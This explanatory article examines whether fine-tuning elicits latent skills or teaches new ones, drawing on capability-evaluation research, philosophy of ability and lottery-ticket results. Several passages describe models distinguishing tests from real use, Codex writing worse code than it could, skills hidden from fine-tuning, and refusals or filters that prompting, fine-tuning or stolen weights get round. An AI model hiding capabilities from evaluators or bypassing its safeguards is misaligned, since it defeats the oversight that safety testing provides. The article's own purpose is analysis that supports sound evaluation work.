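# Whether latent and newly taught capabilities can be told apart in neural networks

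## What it means to say a skill was already in a network

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from hand-written rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, are neural networks that developers train first on a very broad collection of text and later, more briefly, on narrower material. This later training, called fine-tuning, often makes a model much better at some task. People say either that the training elicited a skill the model already had or that it taught the model a new one. A latent capability is a skill that a model is thought to have already but does not show in ordinary use. Researchers disagree about what "already" means here, and about whether anyone can make the distinction precise.

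In a hypothetical case, two models, A and B, take a test on adding two-digit numbers. The test uses an odd notation in which letters stand for digits and each number is written from right to left. Both models get 5% of the sums right. Both then train on solved sums in the same notation and reach 90%, but A needs ten examples and B needs 100,000. Nobody could have told the models apart from their first scores alone, yet most people would say that A could already add and only had to learn the notation, while B had to learn to add.

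There is a decent argument for talking this way. Two-digit numbers form 8,100 ordered pairs (90 × 90), so ten examples show A only about one pair in 800, and A cannot have copied the remaining answers from them. Ten examples are usually enough, however, to work out which letter stands for which digit, since each contains at least six letters. The ability to add was presumably already in A. B's 100,000 examples could have included every pair about twelve times, so B might have learned to add or merely memorised the answers.

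The argument can still mislead. Suppose B already adds well in ordinary digits, but the software that feeds it text splits strings of letters into awkward chunks, and B needed most of the 100,000 examples to learn to handle those chunks. The count would be the same, but it would be wrong to say that B had to learn to add. The count is therefore evidence about what B had before training, and using it as a definition requires a further argument.

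The distinction matters most to people who test models for dangerous skills. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that if a model fails such a test but has the skill in latent form, someone with little data and computing power may be able to elicit it. If the skill has to be taught, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. The gap may be very large. *Bits That Count*, which measures how much models absorb from fine-tuning data, found that eliciting a skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, in many cases a few bits in a single example. A failed test has also become weaker evidence of safety. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities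 could go unnoticed before release.

### Weights, prompts and fine-tuning

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its core is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which set how strongly each unit in the network affects others. Given some text, the function returns a probability for every token that might come next. Training changes the weights in small steps. In the simplest case, these changes raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

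Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. According to Bengio and colleagues, it runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing text but has not been prepared for any particular use. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller or more specific set of data or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are inputs paired with the desired outputs, like the solved sums above. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely.

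Prompting does not change a model's weights. A prompt is the text that a model receives as input, and it may include instructions or a few solved examples for the model to imitate. The model outputs only probabilities, so a separate procedure has to choose the tokens. It can take the most likely token every time, or it can sample, which means drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. With sampling, the same prompt can give different answers on different runs, so the number of runs affects what a test finds. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each run will nearly always fail on a single run, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent runs.

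A model's performance depends on its weights and on other factors, which we can call background conditions. These include the prompt, the sampling method, the tokenizer (the software that cuts text into tokens), and any tools the model can use, such as a calculator.

### Performance on a test and capability

A test score depends on both the model and the conditions under which it is tested. A capability, or skill, is what a model can do reliably under some suitable conditions, whether or not it does so on a given test. Researchers often confuse the two. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticises them for treating results on benchmarks (standardised tests) as general capabilities, even though a benchmark may contain wrong answers or questions that were in the model's training data. A score can therefore overstate a model's capabilities as well as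 understate them.

Cognitive scientists draw a similar distinction, which goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, between competence (the underlying capacity) and performance (its expression on one occasion). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a false-belief test, in which the subject has to keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A base model may be unable to answer in the format the test requires but still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one. Comparing the probabilities may therefore reveal a competence that marking the written answers would miss.

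Real models also face something like the odd notation. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 base models the same 2,000 addition and subtraction problems, written in digits and in words in three languages, with one solved example in each prompt. The median model solved 87.4% of the problems in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The Italian score alone would therefore greatly understate how well these models can do arithmetic. But the digit score doesn't show that they have a latent skill at arithmetic in Italian. They might lack the number words, or fail to connect the words to whatever does the calculating, and it is not obvious which of these gaps should count as lacking the skill.

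Separating capability from performance does not settle what counts as "suitable conditions". Putting ten solved sums in model A's prompt leaves its weights unchanged, while fine-tuning on the same sums changes them, so strictly speaking a different model takes the test after fine-tuning. Yet if A reaches 90% either way, it would be strange to say that it already had the skill in one case and acquired it in the other. Some current usage nevertheless makes the distinction depend on whether training is needed. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) treats a capability as latent if prompting or steering (altering the network's internal activity as it runs) can elicit it, and as absent if it requires explicit training. This usage would class A with B if A responded to fine-tuning on ten examples but not to the same examples in a prompt.

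Two networks can also differ much less than A and B do in how much training they need. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small language models on 10,000 single-digit sums in which zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. Some of the models had first been trained on English text with the arithmetic removed, and the others had seen no text. Neither group could handle zero at first. Both improved substantially after tens or hundreds of examples, but the models with language pretraining needed about half as many. As with A and B, similar initial failures hid a difference, though here it was a factor of two rather than ten thousand. It seems more natural to say that language pretraining gave the models a head start than that one group had the concept of zero all along and the other lacked it. Neither "latent" nor "new" clearly describes a head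 start.

### Five families of definition

The proposals for making "already" precise fall into five families:

- Counterfactual definitions call a skill latent if the model would show it under other conditions, such as a better prompt.
- Budget definitions call it latent if someone can get the model to show it within a stated limit on samples, examples, computing power, changed weights or money.
- Description-length definitions count the bits of information that a prompt, a dataset or a change to the weights must add before the model can do the task, and call the skill latent if the number is small.
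- Circuit definitions look inside the network, and call a skill latent if the trained model does the task with circuits (parts that carry out a particular computation) which it already had.
- Historical definitions call a skill latent if it came from earlier training, and new if it came from the latest round.

Published work often combines a limited fine-tuning budget with knowledge of how models were trained. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), for instance, describes a method that limits the budget by fine-tuning only a random fraction of a model's weights, normally for 100 steps. It measures how far a behaviour emerges compared with fine-tuning all the weights. The method also compares the result with control models that researchers believe lack the hidden behaviour, and that belief has to rest on other evidence, typically what is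 known about the controls' training.

The families can also disagree about a single model. If B adds well in digits and struggles only with the chunks of letters, a circuit definition may well count its skill as latent, because the trained model could be adding with the same parts as before. A definition with a budget of 1,000 examples would not count it as latent, because B needs a hundred times as many.

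### Four tests for a definition

A definition should sort the clear cases correctly. Donoway and colleagues note that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" can all be correct replies to "What is 2 + 2?", and that one example may be enough to show which reply the task calls for. A model that adds without trouble and needs only that example is a clear case of elicitation. A network that starts with random weights and learns chess from millions of games is a clear case of teaching. Learning a ten-digit telephone number that the phone company assigned last week is a less obvious case of teaching, but also a clear one, because no model trained before then can have had the number. Yet the number carries only about 33 bits, and fine-tuning on one example, repeated a few times, may be enough to make a model recite it. A definition that treats anything that takes little training to add as "already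 there" would therefore misclassify the telephone number.

The definition should also exclude some skills. Calling a skill latent whenever the model could produce the right output at all is far too weak a criterion because, as Li and Liu (2026) observe in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, the last step of a language model's calculation gives many token sequences a probability above zero. Even a program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 would meet this criterion, though it would produce a particular 100-token answer only about once in 10^470 attempts. Li and Liu instead use a model's "accessible support", the behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets. A definition can also be too strict. If every hint in a prompt counts as teaching, for example, hardly any skill is latent.

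The verdict should also not depend on an arbitrary choice. Imagine a model C that reaches 90% after 1,000 examples. Whether C already had the skill depends on where we set the cut-off between ten and 100,000 examples, and the case gives no reason to prefer one cut-off over another. The same problem arises with real models. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, fine-tuning only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and fine-tuning thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A smooth S-shaped curve fits the relationship between the number of weights trained and the share of the gap closed, so any cut-off has to be justified on other grounds.

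A verdict that depends on a choice can still be sound. Li and Liu accept that their verdicts are relative to the base model, the method of choosing tokens, the signal that marks an answer as good, and the compute budget. Donoway and colleagues show that their measure of absorbed information can differ for the same model and data if the training procedure changes. They consider this proper because procedures differ in how efficiently they extract information. That seems right, up to a point. "Latent for anyone with $1,000 to spend" is a good relative verdict if the people in question have roughly $1,000. The dependence is a problem when the verdict reverses because of a setting that nobody had a reason to choose.

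Finally, the verdict should answer a question someone has, and different people have different questions. A safety evaluator wants to know how much effort a stranger would need to get the skill out of the model. Someone tracing a dangerous skill to the dataset it came from needs to know the skill's training history, however hard the skill is to bring out. In the version of the case where B adds well in digits but stumbles over the letters, an evaluator worried about sums in letter notation can treat B as lacking the skill when considering anyone who cannot assemble 100,000 examples. That verdict would be badly wrong for a researcher who wants to predict how B will do once somebody fixes the tokenizer.

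## Counterfactual definitions of capability

A counterfactual definition ties a capability to what a model would do under conditions other than those of an ordinary test. OpenAI's researchers needed such a definition in 2021 for their work on Codex, a language model that writes computer programs. When Codex wrote faulty code, it may have been unable to do better, or it may have been able to write good code but was continuing a prompt that already contained bugs. The researchers treated the second case as misalignment, because the model gives users worse code than it could write, even though it can tell what they want. To show misalignment, they first had to show that Codex could write better code.

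*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) offers two sufficient conditions for being capable of a task X:

- Someone can get the model to do X by prompt engineering (searching for an effective prompt), by fine-tuning on much less data than pretraining used, by "model surgery", or by another technique that draws on latent capabilities and does not add new ones.
- The model is capable of some other task Y, and we know that it has to do X in order to do Y.

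The researchers tested Codex on 158 programming problems, sometimes placing three solved examples before each problem, either all correct or all subtly wrong. Codex wrote worse code after the wrong examples, and the gap was larger for bigger models. Its performance after correct examples is good evidence that it could write better code than it did after wrong ones. But to count as misaligned, Codex also had to be capable of recognising when a user wants correct code. The researchers simply assumed that it could easily be fine-tuned to detect an instruction to write correct code. They also acknowledged that unfamiliar input might impair the model's performance, in which case it could write good code, but not after reading bad code. They thought this was unlikely to matter much because the training data contained many similar bugs.

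The condition about prompting and fine-tuning is circular if its closing words apply to every technique on the list. To tell whether a model already had a skill, we would first need to know whether the fine-tuning drew on a latent skill or added a new one, which is the original question. If the closing words apply only to the unnamed "other" techniques, the condition is no longer circular, but it is far too easy to meet. Suppose pretraining used a trillion tokens. Model B's 100,000 solved sums, at about 20 tokens each, come to two million tokens, or 0.0002% of that. B would therefore count as having been able to do sums in the odd notation all along, and a model taught a new telephone number with one example would count as having already known it.

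Defining capability by easy fine-tuning also creates a problem for safety research. Researchers want to know whether fine-tuning reliably brings out everything a model can do, including skills the model might use only when they serve some goal of its own. If "can do" means "will do after a little fine-tuning", the answer is yes by definition, and no experiment could reveal a skill that resists fine-tuning.

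The condition about task Y avoids this problem but has a different one. A model that multiplies two-digit numbers correctly may be unable to add, even though the school method for 23 × 34 requires adding 690 and 92. It may have memorised the products, or it may compute them without that sum. Its answers show that it contains enough information to produce the products, and perhaps enough to work out the sums, which is less than being able to add. Showing that it must add in order to multiply would require looking inside the network. Even then, the network might add as an internal step towards the product but be unable to answer addition questions.

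These objections matter less for how OpenAI's researchers used the definition. The researchers needed only sufficient conditions for a few clear cases, which is not enough for separating latent skills from new ones. They also conceded in a footnote that their account of misalignment had "various problems and subtleties".

### Reliable success under some conditions

A simpler definition leaves out the word "latent". The philosophers Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, call it the orthodox analysis and suggest that machine learning researchers use it. On this analysis, a model can do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds across the task's queries. For addition, a query is a pair of numbers. A prompting strategy, which is one of the background conditions, turns each query into text,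 such as "What is 23 + 34?".

The analysis belongs to a tradition that treats ability as a kind of possibility. In a well-known version, David Lewis argues in *The Paradoxes of Time Travel* (1976) that what someone can do depends on which facts we hold fixed. He says that he can speak Finnish and an ape cannot, because his larynx and nervous system allow it, yet he would be no use as an interpreter in Helsinki because he never learned the language (quoted in the philosopher Ted Sider's notes on the paper).

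We face the same choice with networks. If we hold only the architecture fixed (the layout of units and connections), a network with random weights "can" play chess as long as some setting of its weights would let it play well. It cannot if we also hold the weights fixed. Harding and Sharadin hold both fixed and let everything else vary. Most of the difference between a latent skill and a merely learnable one depends on whether we hold the weights fixed.

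Lewis's account has a flaw that matters less for networks. He speaks of what is "compossible" with the facts, and Garrett (2026), in *Concluding Notes on “The Paradoxes of Time Travel”*, objects that speaking Finnish is logically compatible with never having learned it, since someone could produce perfect Finnish by luck. With a language model, we can ask the more definite question of how often it would succeed under given conditions, because its weights, input and sampling procedure fix the probability of every possible answer.

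The word "reliably" rules out lucky successes. Harding and Sharadin's example is UNIFORM, a random token-picker like the one described earlier. It might match any answer of a real language model by chance, but it would not do so regularly under any conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) recounts a similar example from Anthony Kenny, in which a hopeless darts player hits the bullseye once in a lifetime but still lacks the ability to hit it.

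It also matters whether a definition requires one prompt that works across questions or allows a different prompt for each. Suppose a model answers "yes" to everything under one prompt and "no" to everything under another. For every yes-or-no question, one of the prompts produces the correct answer, but neither is reliable across questions. The orthodox analysis seems to exclude this model because it requires one set of conditions that works for nearly all queries. But Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs, including one that uses the "yes" prompt for exactly those questions whose answer is yes. With that strategy the model is always right, but only because whoever wrote the strategy supplied the answers.

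Harding and Sharadin give a simpler example of success that isn't evidence of a skill. Someone tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without adding. Similar things happen in real tests. They cite work showing that BERT, an early language model, relied largely on crude rules to do well on standard tests of whether one statement follows from others. For example, it accepted conclusions that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples built to defeat these rules. They also cite evidence that GPT-4 had largely memorised a well-known set of questions about cause and effect. A model can therefore succeed reliably, under real conditions, for reasons that have little to do with the skill being tested.

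### What a model would do if it tried

To exclude such cases, Harding and Sharadin add a condition from an old theory that people are able to do whatever they would do if they tried. For them, a model is able to do a task if and only if, under some background conditions, its output is reliably correct across queries when the best explanation of that output is that the model is aiming at the task. They call this aiming "trying" for convenience, and it does not require the model to have a mind or a will.

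Under their test for trying, a model's output should change when the input changes in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. A model that is adding 23 and 34 will change its answer if 24 replaces 23, and will keep it if "the sum of 23 and 34" replaces "23 + 34". A model that is following an instruction to output 57 will also give 57 for 24 + 34, so it fails the test. We can then check that it is following the instruction by replacing 57 in the instruction with another number and seeing whether the output changes to match.

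An evaluator applies the test to each output under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that do not count as attempts, and measures how often the rest are correct. If the model is reliably correct under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on the result when few outputs remain, since a model might try only on a narrow range of queries.

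The test also detects prompts that contain the answer, if the evaluator changes the query and leaves the rest of the prompt fixed. Suppose every prompt includes the correct sum before asking for it. If the evaluator changes one of the numbers being added from 23 to 24 but leaves the printed sum alone, a model that is copying will still give the old sum. If the prompting strategy instead writes a fresh prompt for the changed query, the printed sum changes too, and the model will give the correct answer even though it is only copying.

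Harding and Sharadin accept that the test has limits. It cannot distinguish two skills that always produce the same outputs. In translation, almost any change to a sentence matters, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. And when a model may have memorised its answers, it is unclear how much an evaluator has to reword a question to make it new. In such cases, they think researchers may have to examine the network's internal computations.

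The analysis classifies the models from the earlier example sensibly. If ten solved sums in a prompt are enough for model A to reach 90%, A could already do sums in the odd notation before any fine-tuning. The result is more surprising for the version of B that adds well in ordinary digits but struggles with chunks of letters. Harding and Sharadin treat the tokenizer as a background condition, and they cite work in which a different tokenization significantly improved language models' performance on a set of abstract puzzles. If B would succeed with a tokenizer that separated the letters, B had the ability all along, even though it needed 100,000 examples to show it with its original tokenizer.

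### Fine-tuning and the identity of a model

That verdict depends on what counts as part of the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and weights, and treat tokenizers, sampling methods, prompts and content filters as background conditions. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it produces a second model. The second model's success is therefore only indirect evidence about the first, though they think it can be good evidence if the fine-tuning used very little computing power compared with the original training.

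They treat fine-tuning this way because it is the same kind of process as training a new model that starts from the old one's weights, and the two differ only in degree. This seems right about the process, but it does not follow that elicitation and teaching differ only in degree. The same process may have given one of A and B only a notation and the other a whole skill.

Separating the two models makes the original question clearer. "Did fine-tuning elicit the skill or teach it?" becomes "Were there already background conditions in which the untuned model, with its weights unchanged, would have succeeded when it tried?" That question has an answer even if nobody fine-tunes the model. It also gives the right result for the telephone number. The untuned model can recite the number if the prompt contains it, but if we change a digit in the prompt, the model will recite the changed number, which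 shows that it is copying from the prompt and that the number was not already stored in its weights.

However, part of the old question remains when we use fine-tuning as evidence. Needing little fine-tuning is not enough, as the telephone number example shows. The ten examples were evidence about A only because they could not have contained the other sums. To make this inference, we have to separate what the training data supplied from what the model already had, which is very close to the distinction between teaching and eliciting that the two-model view was meant to replace.

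The same question arises when the examples are in the prompt. Suppose a version of B can fit 100,000 solved sums in its prompt and, after reading them, gets 90% of new sums right. Its weights have not changed, and its outputs respond correctly to changes in the numbers. On the conditional analysis, B could therefore do such sums all along. If the same sums had been used for fine-tuning, the success would have belonged to a second model, which is the same oddity as with A's ten examples.

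Harding and Sharadin might answer that the boundary is a convention, since they describe their choice as largely conventional. Under their rule, something is part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed across all evaluations. But fine-tuning changes the weights. Once it becomes a normal part of testing, the model under this rule seems to be a broader object, such as the original weights together with everything that a permitted amount of training could turn them into. Someone would then have to decide how much training to permit. The two-model view therefore answers the original question for prompts that add little information, but otherwise replaces it with another question.

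The idea of trying may be more useful here than the rule about identity. Harding and Sharadin use it to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of fine-tuning that rewards answers people prefer. They argue that this training usually leaves a model's harmful abilities in place but makes the model less likely to try using them. Their reasons include that it changes the weights relatively little, that further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and that suitable prompts get around it. They draw a similar distinction between two ways of prompting. Solved examples help get the model to attempt the right task, while asking it to reason step by step improves its chance of succeeding when it tries.

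We can use this to divide up an improvement. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model tries 10% of problems and solves half of those, for a score of 5%. After fine-tuning, it tries all of them and solves 90%. If its success rate when trying had stayed at 50%, its score would have risen from 5% to 50%. So 45 points of the improvement come from trying more often and 40 from doing better when it tries. The 45 points may not all be elicitation, because the model may at first have tried only the easiest problems, in which case 50% overstates what it could do on the rest. Some of the other 40 points may not be new skill either, since a better prompt might have produced them without any training.

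### Able if it tried, but unable to try

The oldest serious objection to conditional theories of ability concerns people who would succeed if they tried but cannot try. Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, traces it to Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer in the 1960s. Lehrer imagines a person with a pathological aversion to red candy. This person may be unable to try to take a piece, even though they would take one if they tried. It seems wrong to say that they are able to take one.

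Harding and Sharadin imagine a model in the same position, fine-tuned so well that no prompt could get it to try to produce hate speech. We would want to say that training had removed the ability. Yet it may still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, and then on the conditional analysis it would still have the ability. They are not sure that the conditional has a definite truth value in this case, because their notion of trying is so thin. Their test is also difficult to apply to such a model in practice, because there are no attempts to score.

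Harding and Sharadin suggest a revised definition, taken from the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues. Under this definition, a person is able to do something if some action is "practically available" to them and they would do the thing if they tried that action. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin propose measuring an action's availability by the total probability of the outputs that would carry it out. If hate speech has almost no probability under any prompt, it is not available, and the model lacks the ability to produce it.

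Kittle argues that the repair fails for people. Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as available if the person could reasonably decide in favour of it. But someone might have a phobia without knowing it, decide to take the candy, and find that they cannot even try. Kittle's deeper objection is that theories of this kind treat trying to do something as simply acting with that aim, so asking whether someone can try is already asking about an ability. If the added condition is wrong about when someone can try, the counterexamples return. A correct condition would already be a theory of ability, making the conditional unnecessary.

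I think the version for language models avoids the charge of circularity, because we can define a probability without mentioning an ability. But it needs a cut-off. A model might produce an attempt once in ten runs, once in a million or once in 10^400, and the theory doesn't specify how rare attempts must be before the action counts as unavailable. Li and Liu's "accessible support" also needs a cut-off, and its finite budgets make that cut-off explicit.

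### Masked abilities

A model may also have an ability that something outside it blocks, which philosophers call masking. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a crystal glass packed with styrofoam is still fragile, although it would not break if struck. Harding and Sharadin apply the idea to an imaginary content filter that stops every harmful output before it reaches the user. The model and filter together cannot produce harmful text for the user. The model itself keeps its general ability to produce such text but lacks the ability in that deployment, much as a trained tennis player without a racquet has the general ability to serve but cannot serve at that moment.

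Some philosophers have tried to build a theory of ability on this comparison, in which a person's ability to do something is a disposition to do it when they try. They say that dispositions, like the fragility of the glass, survive masking. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, find that this approach inherits some of the problems of the conditional analysis. Randolph Clarke objects that if an obstacle would prevent me from doing something, and neither its presence nor its effect is up to me, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to do it, whatever general capacity I have.

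Both senses are useful for language models. Clarke's sense applies to a customer who can reach a model only through a company's filter. The general sense applies to anyone who might steal the weights and run them without the filter. People who disagree about whether such a model "has" a dangerous capability may have different users in mind.

The comparison is less helpful when the safeguard is trained into the weights. A filter masks the ability of an unchanged model, but on Harding and Sharadin's view, training a model to refuse requests produces a second model, and fine-tuning away the refusals produces a third. A user might not be able to tell the filter from the refusals. The third model's success doesn't prove that the second could do the task, though it may be strong evidence if the fine-tuning was brief and its data contained nothing about the task.

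Philosophers imagine a fragile glass that would turn to steel just before anything struck it, so the test for fragility would remove it. Similarly, one could imagine a model whose weights were arranged so that any fine-tuning destroyed a certain skill. Fine-tuning would then fail to reveal the skill, although a suitable prompt might still bring it out.

### Why a failed search does not prove absence

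Under both the orthodox and the conditional analysis, a model has a capability if there is some set of conditions in which it succeeds. One example is enough to prove this, but disproving it requires ruling out every set of conditions. If someone finds a working prompt ten years after a model's release, the model had the capability all along, and anyone who said it didn't was wrong.

Evaluators cannot test a model under every set of conditions, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 prompts of 1,000 tokens, even before counting different tools or sampling methods. Under Harding and Sharadin's procedure, evaluators try several sets of conditions and conclude that the model lacks the ability if it succeeds under none of them. But Harding and Sharadin's definition covers every set of conditions, so the procedure can at most show that the model fails under those the evaluators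 tried.

Evaluators of dangerous skills face this problem in practice. METR (2024), which runs such evaluations, notes that even if nobody can steal and fine-tune a model, it is hard to put an upper limit on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) judges it extremely likely that current evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out a system's full capabilities. Evaluators can partly compensate by giving themselves advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous skill.

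Fine-tuning is a powerful way to search for capabilities, but it can fail. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* lists some mundane reasons. A model might do a task best by a strategy that no human would use, so training it to imitate human demonstrations would make it perform below its ability. The training might need more examples than the evaluators have, and with some architectures it might not converge.

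Proving that a model has an ability is easier than proving that it lacks one, but a single correct answer is not enough. The model has to succeed reliably, and by doing the task rather than by copying, recalling memorized answers or applying a crude rule. If it succeeds after fine-tuning, that shows the fine-tuned model has the ability. Concluding that the original model also had it requires a further argument about what the fine-tuning data supplied.

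A failed search for a skill is evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger if the search was likely to find the skill had it been there. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a skill or lack it, and our search never finds a skill that is absent. If the search would find the skill 80% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers the probability that the model has it to about 17%. If it would find the skill only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 44%. We can't estimate this success rate from the model's failures alone, so we have to measure it by trying the same methods on models known to have the skill.

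We can prove that a model lacks a capability when the range of conditions is small enough to check. Harding and Sharadin mention customer service systems in which users choose from a fixed menu of queries and the company's software writes the prompts. If the menu has 200 items and the system always takes the most likely token, 200 runs will show everything the model can do for those users. The result holds only for that deployment, and would no longer hold if the company added a free-text box. For a model that people can prompt as they like, the range has to be limited in some other way, such as by how much they can spend.

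## The objection that every learnable skill is already latent

Without some limit on the conditions that count, a definition of latent skill may fail to exclude anything at all. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A skill is latent in a model if some intervention would bring it out.
2. Training is an intervention.
3. So any skill that a model could learn through training is already latent in it.

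If every learnable skill is already latent, then "latent" just means "learnable", and training never teaches anything. This is a practical problem for people who test models for dangerous skills. They fine-tune a model to rule out poor prompting as the cause of a low score, but enough fine-tuning data might produce a high score on any test. For example, a billion tokens of virology papers would presumably improve almost any language model's results on a virology test. If success after fine-tuning proves that a skill was latent, nearly all language models have latent expertise in virology.

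John Locke used the same argument against innate knowledge in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690). His opponents held that certain truths are in the mind from birth, even in children who have never thought of them. Locke replied that if "in the mind" means only that the mind is able to learn these truths, then every truth that anyone ever learns is innate, and his opponents' doctrine is no different from the view that no knowledge is innate.

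Gottfried Leibniz replied to this objection in his *New Essays on Human Understanding*, which he wrote in the early 1700s. He argued that if a block of marble has veins that trace the figure of Hercules, then Hercules is in a way innate in it, even though a sculptor still has to work to uncover the veins. Hercules is not innate in a uniform block, because the sculptor could carve any other figure from it just as well. On this view, an untrained network that could learn chess is like the uniform block, and the skill is not yet in it. Several results about neural networks challenge this reply because they seem to find fully formed skills in untrained networks.

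### Trained-quality networks inside random ones

Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched for good image classifiers inside untrained networks. They gave each connection a fixed random weight and a score. The score rose when labelled images indicated that using the connection would improve the output. At each step, the network used only the highest-scoring connections in each layer. A list of which connections to keep is called a mask.

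Their best result came from a network with 69 million weights, of which the mask kept 30%, or 20.6 million. The masked network correctly classified 73.3% of images on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. ResNet-34, a network with 21.8 million weights, gets the same score after normal training. Normal training of all 69 million weights did better, at 78.1%. The masked network's score also depended on how the random weights were chosen. It was 73.3% when the weights in each layer had the same size and differed only in sign, and about 68% when they were drawn from a bell curve.

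*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) showed that this is not limited to image recognition. For any target network of a common type whose weights stay within certain bounds, a random network that is twice as deep and wide enough can, with high probability, be masked to match the target arbitrarily closely on every input of limited size. The proof copies the target piece by piece, using the fact that among enough random connections, a few will have nearly the values needed to imitate any given weight. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target, but it could still be enormous for realistic networks.

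In *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020) sharply reduced the required size of the random network by approximating each target weight with a sum of random numbers. To find one random number within 0.01 of a target between −1 and 1, you need to draw about a hundred. But ten random numbers have 1,024 subsets, and one of those subsets will probably have a sum that close. The random network therefore only has to be wider than the target network by a logarithmic factor. As a test, they rebuilt a trained network that reads handwritten digits, replacing each of its 397,000 weights with a sum of random numbers. They drew 3,725,871 random numbers in all, and the accuracy stayed at 97.19%.

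These proofs covered simple networks. Language models are transformers, whose distinctive part is attention, a mechanism that sets how much each token draws on the others. In *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025) extended the result to attention, and then to whole transformers without normalization layers. Practical models normally include these layers, which rescale the network's internal values.

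The objector can therefore claim that a random network already contains a smaller network that recognises photographs, and not only that the random network could learn to recognise them. On this view, the smaller network's weights are already set, and training only removes the rest of the network.

### Random transformers with trained embeddings

Removing connections still alters the network. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) instead trained only a transformer's input and output layers and froze everything between them at its random starting values. The input layer turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the output layer turns the network's internal numbers into token probabilities. Zhong and Andreas argue that if the model then does a task, the random interior could already do it, given a suitable encoding of inputs and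 outputs.

Two-layer random transformers with 1,024 numbers per token scored 100% on four tasks: adding modulo 199, adding ten-digit numbers, finding the value that followed a marker earlier in the input, and judging whether brackets balance. The bracket result is striking because the task has only four tokens, so the trained parts, the token embeddings and the output layer, had only 8,192 adjustable numbers in total. The test sequences had up to 60 brackets, so the embeddings cannot have contained a table of answers. But the task is easy to score well on, since a random transformer with only 16 numbers per token scored 87.3%.

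The result for modular addition is less clear. The trained embeddings arranged the 199 numbers in a circle, as fully trained models often do. Adding numbers arranged this way is like adding angles on a clock face, so the encoding already contains much of what there is to know about this kind of addition. The random interior also contributed something, because the model was right about pairs missing from its training data. Still, the phrase "given a suitable encoding" can hide a lot of teaching. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, found a similar effect with masks. On a large translation dataset, their masked random network scored 17.29 on a standard quality scale, and 25.24 when they gave it embeddings from a trained model.

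Zhong and Andreas also trained models to memorise a table with no pattern, which assigned a random number from 1 to 512 to each pair of numbers in that range. Fully trained transformers got 80.5% right, and those with a random interior got 4.5%. The random interior could help with addition or brackets, but it could not contain a table that the experimenters had just made up.

### Prompts that can produce any function

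The objection can be made even when a network's weights stay fixed. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a single attention unit with fixed weights can approximate any continuous function, given the right prefix before its input. The prefix is a list of freely chosen vectors that need not correspond to words. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) had proved a related result for a larger, specially constructed transformer.

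This result was surprising because Petrov and his colleagues had earlier proved that a prefix cannot change how a transformer distributes its attention over the user's own text (Petrov 2025, *Universal In-context Approximation*). That seemed to make prompting strictly weaker than fine-tuning, and to support the view that prompts can only bring out capabilities the model already has. The later proof gets around the restriction by using attention to the prefix itself. The model stays the same size however accurate the approximation has to be, so any extra accuracy must come from the prefix.

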